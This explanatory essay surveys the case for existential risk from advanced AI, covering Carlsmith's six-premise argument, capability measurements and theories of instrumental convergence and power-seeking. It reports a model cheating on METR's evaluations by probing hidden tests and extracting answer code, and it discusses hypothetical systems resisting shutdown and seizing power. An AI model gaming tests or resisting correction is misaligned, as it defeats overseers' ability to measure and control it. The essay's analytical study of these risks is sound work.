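# The case for existential risk from advanced AI: its premises, risk models and worldviews

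## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The case for existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence is an argument that AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives the shortest version, which has two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful. The second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Other authors write "disempower" instead of "destroy", meaning that nearly all humans permanently lose the ability to steer their collective future.

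If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The first premise could be false because the science turns out to be too hard, or because humanity bans the research in time. Even if the first is true, the second could be false because the systems' goals give them no reason to attack us, or because people can find and switch off any that would attack. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call each of these four scenarios a survival story.

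The three authors use "extremely powerful" to mean having whatever capabilities a system would need to threaten humanity's survival. This makes the first premise easier to meet than it sounds, since it doesn't require superintelligence (a system that vastly exceeds humans in virtually all areas), and they think AI of roughly human-level intelligence could be dangerous enough. The argument then depends heavily on the second premise, because a system that could destroy humanity might never do so. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the argument into six premises and spends most of his effort on whether such a system would use that ability.

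### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He uses "humanity" as shorthand and does not mean to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*, according to an explanation quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts these catastrophes by the future that humanity can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord described two catastrophes that leave survivors: a disaster that ruins the environment and reduces people to foraging forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world permanently.

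*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the definition would at least have to specify premature extinction. Our descendants might also evolve into a different species, which would end *Homo sapiens* without being a disaster. And the definition would leave out outcomes that people who study these risks fear about as much as extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship in which most future people live badly.

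"Potential" is also hard to define. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, with around a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. If humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, this takeover destroys none of that potential, because the best future is still possible. Greaves thinks this is the wrong conclusion, and it is hard to disagree. She prefers to use expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value humanity would lose by going extinct immediately. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship is worth 0 (invented numbers), and freedom was certain before the takeover, expected value falls from 100 to 1. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe even though someone might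 overthrow the dictatorship. An AI takeover could likewise qualify without being strictly irreversible.

Not every bad outcome is equally bad, though, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne separate four.

| Outcome | What it means | Do they count it as existential? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No human life remains | Yes |
| Near-extinction | The human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years | Yes |
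| Loss of autonomy | AI systems are so dominant that humans cannot make meaningful choices or control their own destiny | Yes |
| Loss of political control | AI systems rule over humanity, but people may keep a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives | No |

They use "catastrophe" on its own for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more, whether or not this threatens the long-term future.

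Leaving out the loss of political control is a choice of terms, and they invite readers to substitute their own. But it matters when comparing authors. Carlsmith's argument runs through the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. A world in which AI systems govern for good while people keep their homes and hobbies would seem to fit that description, and yet on the other three philosophers' terms humanity has survived. (Carlsmith treats it as a further question whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and gives that question its own premise.)

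Suppose someone thinks the worst that AI will do is extinction with probability 2%, near-extinction with 1%, loss of autonomy with 4%, and loss of political control with 8%. If a journalist asks for this person's "P(doom)", the usual slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, the person could truthfully answer 2%, 7% or 15%, depending on which of these outcomes count as doom. Even people who agree about the risks could publish very different figures if they use different definitions or time frames. Carlsmith's estimates cover the years up to 2070, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years.

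### Misalignment and power-seeking

The argument also requires a reason for a powerful system to do any of this, and the usual one is misalignment. A misaligned system has objectives that lead it to behave in ways its makers did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence. An AI built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudged which way a share would move. Its makers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what they wanted, so the fault lies in its competence. He compares this failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, which the employee may do very skillfully.

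Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives or from something else. He relies on an intuitive notion of the difference, and suggests that one could if necessary drop the word "alignment" and talk only about unintended behaviour. That seems fine for describing accidents, but it suits the overall argument less well, because the argument depends on systems that competently pursue the wrong objectives.

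Most misalignment would not threaten anyone's long-term future. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI runs the electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms. Town B suffers, perhaps badly, but the harm goes no further. The same system would be power-seeking if it hacked into other computers to get more processing power, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it from the grid. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with other goals. People and companies do this all the time, but Carlsmith is concerned with power-seeking that a system's makers did not intend and that comes from problems with its objectives. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stop anyone from cleaning it up.

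Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. If that is right, a flawed goal and some ability to plan may be enough to make a system dangerous, even if it doesn't hate people or want power for its own sake. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, the grid AI might plan cleverly on behalf of town A but never consider plans that involve getting more power.

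A system can also have dangerous dispositions that never show. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if no physically possible input would make it misbehave because of its objectives, and practically aligned if no input it will actually receive would do so. He says we ultimately care about practical alignment, but he thinks builders should treat it as a red flag if a system would seize power in circumstances that merely happen not to arise.

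### Credences and conditional probabilities

The probabilities in this debate are credences, meaning people's own probabilities for a claim. They are not measured frequencies, because the arrival of advanced AI can't be repeated to count how often it ends in disaster. Ord told Fitch that for existential risks we have to use "evidential probabilities", judgments based on the best available evidence and some forward thinking. He granted that this kind of conjecture is much less certain than scientists are used to and carries its own risk of overreaction. Carlsmith calls his estimates subjective and highly unstable, but he gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" is less informative and harder to disagree with productively.

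A conditional probability is the probability of a claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true. Take the two-premise argument again, with invented numbers. Someone gives 60% to AI becoming extremely powerful. Then, *assuming that it does*, they give 20% to its destroying humanity. With a vertical bar for "given", the probability of both is:

P(powerful and destroys) = P(powerful) × P(destroys | powerful) = 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

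So this person's overall credence in destruction is 12%. The 20% is conditional on the first premise being true, and a reader who takes it for the overall forecast will think the person much more worried than they are. The opposite mistake is to lower the 20% because powerful AI might never arrive. The 60% already accounts for that doubt, so multiplying the two numbers would then count it twice.

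The split also helps explain why estimates change over time. If rapid progress convinced this person that powerful AI was certain, their total would rise from 12% to 20%, without any change in what they believe such systems would do.

### Where the argument came from

The argument's first idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The abstract of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough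 to tell us how to keep it under control". In a passage quoted in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), he also said it was more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about dates in this field, but his reasoning about machines that design machines doesn't depend on it.

Good's proviso later became the main subject. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and present their institute's purpose as reducing the risk that one ends in catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks. His August 2006 draft opens with the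 claim that AI's greatest danger is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covered the subject at book length. Brundage (2015), who reviewed it for *Futures*, describes it as moving from the paths by which superintelligence might arrive to the dangers and then to strategies.

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He regards it as a version of the same core argument, but he puts less weight than some earlier work on an extremely rapid jump in capabilities, on systems that improve themselves, and on one actor coming to dominate the world. He also tries to avoid assuming that an AI maximizes a mathematical utility function. He assigns a probability to every premise, so critics can say which number they think is wrong.

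### The comparison with a second species

Many people first meet the argument as an analogy. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls it the gorilla problem, and Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the second species argument. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, apparently because of our intelligence rather than our physical strength. If we build machines that are to us as we are to chimpanzees, they may come to control what happens to us. In a later essay, Carlsmith reduces this to a single premise, that artificial general intelligences (AIs with broad, human-like abilities) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He likes the argument as an intuition pump but says its logic is very far from airtight.

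His report lists some gaps in the argument. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence does not bring control by itself. Intelligence may not even be the right explanation for human power. A single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that much of that power comes from culture and accumulated technology.

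Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI systems. They choose what to train, and they can test a system before giving it anything important to do. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, because some control may not be enough to get the results they want. He finds the parallels between evolution and current machine learning "somewhat sobering" in this respect.

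In Bostrom's parable, some sparrows set out to find an owl chick and train it as their servant. The parable doesn't say what happens, but its choice of animals steers the reader toward expecting a bad outcome. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that this is one analogy among many. Species can also live in mutualism, where each provides something of value to the other, so the question is which relationship is more likely between humans and AGI.

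The comparison with other animals is a decent reason to be careful about building things smarter than ourselves. But the probability of disaster depends on what goals the systems would have and how well their makers could shape them, and more animal examples can't tell us that. Ngo therefore restates the second species argument as four premises: we'll build AIs much more intelligent than humans, they will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals, those goals will by default be misaligned with what we want, and such agents would gain power over us.

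### Premises, risk models and worldviews

People who accept all of Ngo's premises may still expect quite different futures. Some might expect a single system to seize control within days, while others might expect many systems to gradually take over the economy until human decisions stop mattering. These are different risk models. A risk model describes the causal steps by which advanced AI would lead to catastrophe and the assumptions those steps need. Carlsmith's premises are compatible with both models because they require only that humans permanently lose power, whether to one system or to many. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set aside the question of how AI would cause catastrophe. In some other risk models, the AI does exactly what its users want and the danger comes from the users, so a premise about misalignment doesn't apply to those models.

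Other disagreements come from a person's worldview, which is a connected set of background assumptions about intelligence, technology and institutions that determines how they interpret new evidence. If an AI system stole a large sum of money and its operators shut it down within a week, someone who expects societies to learn from accidents would probably find this reassuring, since the failure was survivable and the correction worked. Someone who expects competition to override caution would ask what happens when the next system is better at hiding. The two could agree on every fact about the theft and still change their credences in opposite directions.

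## The argument in six premises and its arithmetic

Carlsmith's six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it are true. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in ways their makers never intended than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy.
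4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Premise 3 can be true even if safe systems are possible, as long as dangerous ones are much easier to make and someone would be tempted to use them. The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a small fraction of Covid-19's cost to the United States, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion. The world has survived disasters of this size before, so the argument needs premise 5 to show that the harm would become permanent.

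### What makes a system APS

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A self-driving car that drove better than any human would still lack advanced capability, because driving well doesn't bring much power. The system has to do its tasks more or less without human help, but it doesn't have to be good at everything. He considers advanced capability a weaker condition than human-level AI or superintelligence.

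Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it keeps a room at a set temperature without making plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner for that reason alone, because writing a plan is different from choosing its own actions to achieve an objective.

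A system has strategic awareness if it plans using a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also plans, but its model covers only the board. A strategically aware system could work out, roughly as well as a person could, what more computing power would let it do or what would happen if it resisted a shutdown.

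The definition doesn't require many of the properties people often associate with dangerous AI. An APS system's goals needn't be simple, long-term or constant. It needn't be able to modify itself, it may plan only after someone gives it a task, and it may consist of many parts, none of which plans. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold that any dangerous system would have to pass, and he accepts that some systems that pass it won't be very threatening. He also lists the vagueness of these concepts among the most likely ways his argument could mislead, and he couldn't say whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, really plans.

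### The credences and their product

These are his figures from April 2021.

| Premise | Credence, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
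| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that people will have both the means and the motive to build APS systems by 2070. Much of the reduction after that comes from two 40% estimates, one for the relative difficulty of building safe systems and one for the step from a very expensive disaster to permanent disempowerment. Premise 6 hardly changes the total, and he says he hasn't thought about it much.

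Carlsmith has limited confidence in the 5% estimate. When he used low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in replies to early readers he put the bottom of that range at 0.1%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The range is this wide because multiplying the premises compounds modest disagreements about each one. Assigning 46% to every premise gives about 1%, while assigning 86% gives about 40%, though neither figure would seem extreme for any single premise.

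He has two more general doubts, and both suggest that 5% might be too high. The story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but admits that this is difficult.

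In another respect the method makes the number too low. He calls the product a lower bound because AI could seize power before 2070 even if one of the premises were false. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Someone might deploy by accident a system that nobody found attractive. Or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and anything that happens after 2070. (Some critics think that multiplying so many steps biases the answer downward in any case, although his own three-premise version also comes to about 5%.)

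In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises in the report. When he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, he gave a "double-digit" probability in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate has no end date and isn't tied to the six premises, so it doesn't show which premise, if any, he has become more worried about.

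### Whether APS systems will be feasible

Carlsmith spends only about a page on premise 1 and relies heavily on other people's forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had built a model that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. This model produced a probability of more than 65% that by 2070 AI would transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.

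AI experts surveyed in 2017 gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Depending on how the survey asked, they put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 at more than 30% or more than 50%, but the chance of full automation of labour by then at only 3% or 10%. Carlsmith didn't think the specific numbers deserved much weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65% himself, but anything under 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident".

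More direct evidence now comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR has people with the relevant skills do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. This length, called the model's 50% time horizon, is the time a person would need for the task, and the AI may finish much sooner.

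In its January update, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which would still leave roughly a fiftyfold increase in under two and a half years. On the January figures, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

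METR then started to run out of hard enough tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models had nearly saturated even the newly enlarged set. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this result doesn't show how far above 16 hours the model's horizon is.

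Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

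METR has responded by trying other kinds of task. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five, including a contest in training a small language model and a dataset of conceptual arguments. On 20 November, it published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical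 arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in real work. Tests tend to use tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and he thinks this favors tasks that are less messy than ordinary jobs. OpenAI's own data give him some support. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If those figures are right, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research work is probably no more than a few hours, well below the best result on METR's tasks.

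The same agents completed only 23% and 13% of such tasks in March, though, so they are improving quickly by this measure too. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models got better, which makes the rate of improvement hard to measure. Results also vary by type of work, with the agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models.

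Models look less capable in professional work outside AI companies. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them in eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology, chip design and finance, and the best model scored 12%. Scores on a new test built for the strongest models usually start low, so we can infer little from this one about how soon they will rise. Still, these fields are fairly close to the tasks Carlsmith had in mind, so the result is a reason not to treat premise 1 as already true.

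But most of this dispute is about the next few years, and premise 1 allows until 2070. Even if Naam is right that progress on real work is much slower than METR's charts imply, more than four decades remain. The weakness in judgment may last longer than the other gaps, since it is harder to train a system where nobody can check success quickly. The premise might still hold, because a system could have advanced capability through hacking or scientific research while remaining a poor political strategist. The 65% figure now looks too low, because keeping it would mean expecting progress to stall for a very long time, though that could happen.

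### Whether anyone would build agents

Premise 2 concerns the incentives to build APS systems, since people might choose to build something else even if such systems become feasible. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. So premise 2 can be true even if no customer particularly wants an AI that plans.

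Carlsmith expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. Running a good experiment, selling a new product or achieving a military goal means acting in a complicated, unfamiliar environment with few chances for trial and error. It helps to predict what each action would lead to, choose on that basis, and understand who else is involved and what they might do. Even a system that only answers questions might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued that we want to be at our destination without driving, rather than to get good advice from Google Maps about a route.

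The available techniques might also lead developers to build planners. Most useful tasks may lack enough data to train a dedicated system, so it could be more efficient to train one system to understand broadly how the world works and then adapt it to particular jobs. If developers train that system on huge amounts of internet text, they can't easily stop it from learning about its own strategic situation.

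If planning helps with a task, training a system hard enough on that task could produce planning as a by-product, even if nobody aimed for it and the task was only to predict text. The designers might not be able to tell. Carlsmith puts less weight on this possibility and on the available techniques than on usefulness. He says it would be a substantial source of comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the things we want done.

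He is also wary of his own argument. People often claim that an AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks such claims have a poor track record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected automated driving to need it. Much of his 20% doubt about premise 2 comes from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less necessary than they seem.

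In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI could take the form of a collection of specialized services instead of general agents. One service might translate documents and another classify proteins, each far better than any human at its own job but without any wider goal.

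There are good arguments for this. Many valuable tasks don't seem to require agentic planning, and specialization has benefits in AI, as it does in factories. If agents are dangerous, people who take the danger seriously also have a reason to invest in other systems.

Carlsmith replies that services can add up to an agent. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into jobs for other systems. None of these parts is trying to increase the company's earnings, but the whole is, because the company designed it to. People could carry out some of the steps, which would be a useful check. But they are slow, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that competition would push companies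 to remove them as the other parts got faster, though Drexler disagrees.

Carlsmith seems right that an agent made of services is still an agent. Carlsmith also points out that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals, and an APS system doesn't need either trait. Drexler's proposal is still relevant, because people could probably inspect and stop a set of separate services more easily than a single large network, particularly if a human still had to approve each plan. The proposal might therefore reduce the risk at the later premises even if it didn't affect premise 2.

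Developers now deploy agents widely. According to the same report of OpenAI's figures, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October 2026, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep access to the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. OpenAI sells agents, and its researchers aren't typical workers, so other employers may value agents much less. Even so, these figures make the argument from usefulness hard to dismiss.

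These agents resemble Drexler's services in that people give them limited tasks and start many of them at once. They would still count as planners under Carlsmith's definition, because a system can plan to complete a task without having any goal before the task begins or after it ends.

### Whether current systems plan strategically

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives fairly strong evidence of planning. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 99.9% and used about half as many actions per level as human solvers did on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It scored 62.7% when the model ran with neutral software instead of the special set-up behind the higher score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, cautions that closed puzzles don't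 capture the real world's complexity. Success on them can't show strategic awareness either, for much the same reason that AlphaGo's victories couldn't.

Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Current language models can explain why an AI might want more computing power or resist shutdown, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge, but it is hard to tell whether they use it when they plan. Carlsmith saw this problem with GPT-3, since a system's outputs needn't show what kind of reasoning produced them.

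GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is open to both readings. To get at hidden tests, the model apparently had to represent that they existed and act on this to improve its score, which looks like planning with some awareness of its situation. A sceptic could reply that training rewards passing tests, so the model may just have learned tricks that work on tests. METR believes its prompts can affect how often models cheat. Even if the model was planning, knowing how to find a test's answers falls far short of knowing how to gain power over people. Strategy in the wider sense is probably more like designing a useful evaluation, which models still do badly.

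So current systems may not be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, but premise 2 doesn't require them to be. It concerns what people will have reason to build by 2070. If businesses and armies are already willing to pay for agents that understand little about their surroundings, they would presumably pay more for agents that understand a lot. The 80% estimate therefore also seems somewhat low.

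### The product if both premises are true

Superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 already gave both premises higher figures than Carlsmith had. Suppose we go further and treat premises 1 and 2 as certain, while keeping his 2021 figures for everything else:

1.00 × 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

The probability of catastrophe by 2070 is then about 10%, or about 9% if each of the two premises is assigned 95%. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable, or that companies want agents, can therefore no more than roughly double his original estimate by itself. His revised total of more than 10% is slightly above this limit. Either he had become more worried about a later premise by May 2022, or the new total included some scenarios that don't fit the premises.

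Keeping the other four figures fixed may also be a mistake. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 assumed only that APS systems would be feasible before 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling their objectives. If they arrive within a few years, developers will have had much less time. The systems would also come from something like current machine learning, where developers select systems for their measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, and he expected this to make alignment harder. Both are reasons for an estimate above 40%. But developers are getting a lot of practice with weaker agents that do short tasks under supervision, and systems like that may have little reason to seek power.

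## Why advanced systems might seek power their makers did not intend

Premise 3 is about systems more capable than today's agents. It is true only if systems with flawed objectives tend to seek power and developers find those flaws hard to avoid or detect. Philosophers have mostly argued about the tendency to seek power, while the difficulty of preventing it depends on how machine learning works in practice.

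### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an arbitrarily intelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. If the thesis is true, we can't count on a very capable system to work out what is good and then want it, because it might understand human values very well and have no interest in acting on them.

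But this is only a claim about what is possible, and it leaves open how likely any particular goal is. A chess grandmaster could in principle want to lose every game. Few do, because people who spend years learning to win usually want to win. Gallow raises a similar point about AI: if we train a system for a task, it seems more likely to want to do that task than to have one of the countless other goals it could have had. (He sets this aside so that he can test the rest of Bostrom's argument.)

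Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the orthogonality thesis more modestly, to claim that training a system to be very good at working out how to achieve things doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. That claim is hard to deny, but the thesis doesn't justify the much bigger step of treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals.

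### Why power would be useful

Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) made the best-known case for instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. If someone switches off an agent that wants paperclips, or changes its goal, there will probably be fewer paperclips. Russell makes the same point with the example of fetching coffee, which an agent can't do if it's dead.

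How much an agent would gain from surviving and acquiring resources depends on its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a coffee-fetching machine needs to survive only until it has delivered the coffee. An agent with a large goal that takes decades would benefit from surviving much longer and acquiring far more resources.

Carlsmith expects that, by default, APS systems with flawed objectives will seek power in some circumstances, because power helps with objectives almost by definition and a strategically aware planner can notice this. As a simple example, he describes how OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and then to lock away the ramps the seekers were using to get over the barricades. OpenAI had rewarded the teams only for hiding or finding, not for controlling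 blocks or ramps. He admits that it isn't clear how much these AIs were planning, and nobody was trying to discourage them from grabbing things.

One objection is that most people can plan well but don't seem especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on what they would have to do or give up to get it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and usually fails, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. A much more capable system might gain a lot of power with about as little effort. Gallow objects that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so anyone who claims that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence is already assuming something about its desires.

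The argument doesn't infer anything from human nature, so it isn't answered by the objection some people raise, that humans seek power because evolution selected for it and AI won't share that history. Carlsmith takes a better version of the objection seriously. Evolution wasn't trying to prevent power-seeking, whereas developers will be, and preventing it may turn out to be easy. If so, premise 3 could fail even though power is useful for nearly every goal.

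### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument mathematically. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. It follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing the actions that earn the most reward over time. They ask what such agents tend to do across many different ways of assigning rewards to the states.

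In a simplified version of their example, an agent first chooses whether to switch off or stay on. If it switches off, it stays off forever. If it stays on, it can go to room A or room B and remain there. Suppose the three final states are worth 0, 5 and 10, but we don't know which is worth what, so there are six possibilities.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
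| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six possible rankings of the rewards. With 99 rooms instead of two, and a different reward for every state, staying on would be best in 99% of the rankings, because being shut off would have the highest reward in only 1% of them.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly the reward it could get from there by acting perfectly, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has switched off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two rooms has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

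The general result compares two choices, one of which offers a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps more. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, if any reward function's rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many rearrangements favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of final situations within reach. An optimal player who cares about the long run will therefore avoid dying under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

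The theorem assumes a perfect agent in a finite world that it can observe completely. Later papers extended the results to some imperfect policies and to agents that learn goals of their own, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so we shouldn't expect a random one.

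### How much follows for trained systems

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last of these, but most of the reasoning so far supports only the first. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he suspects that most wouldn't want to even if they expected to succeed.

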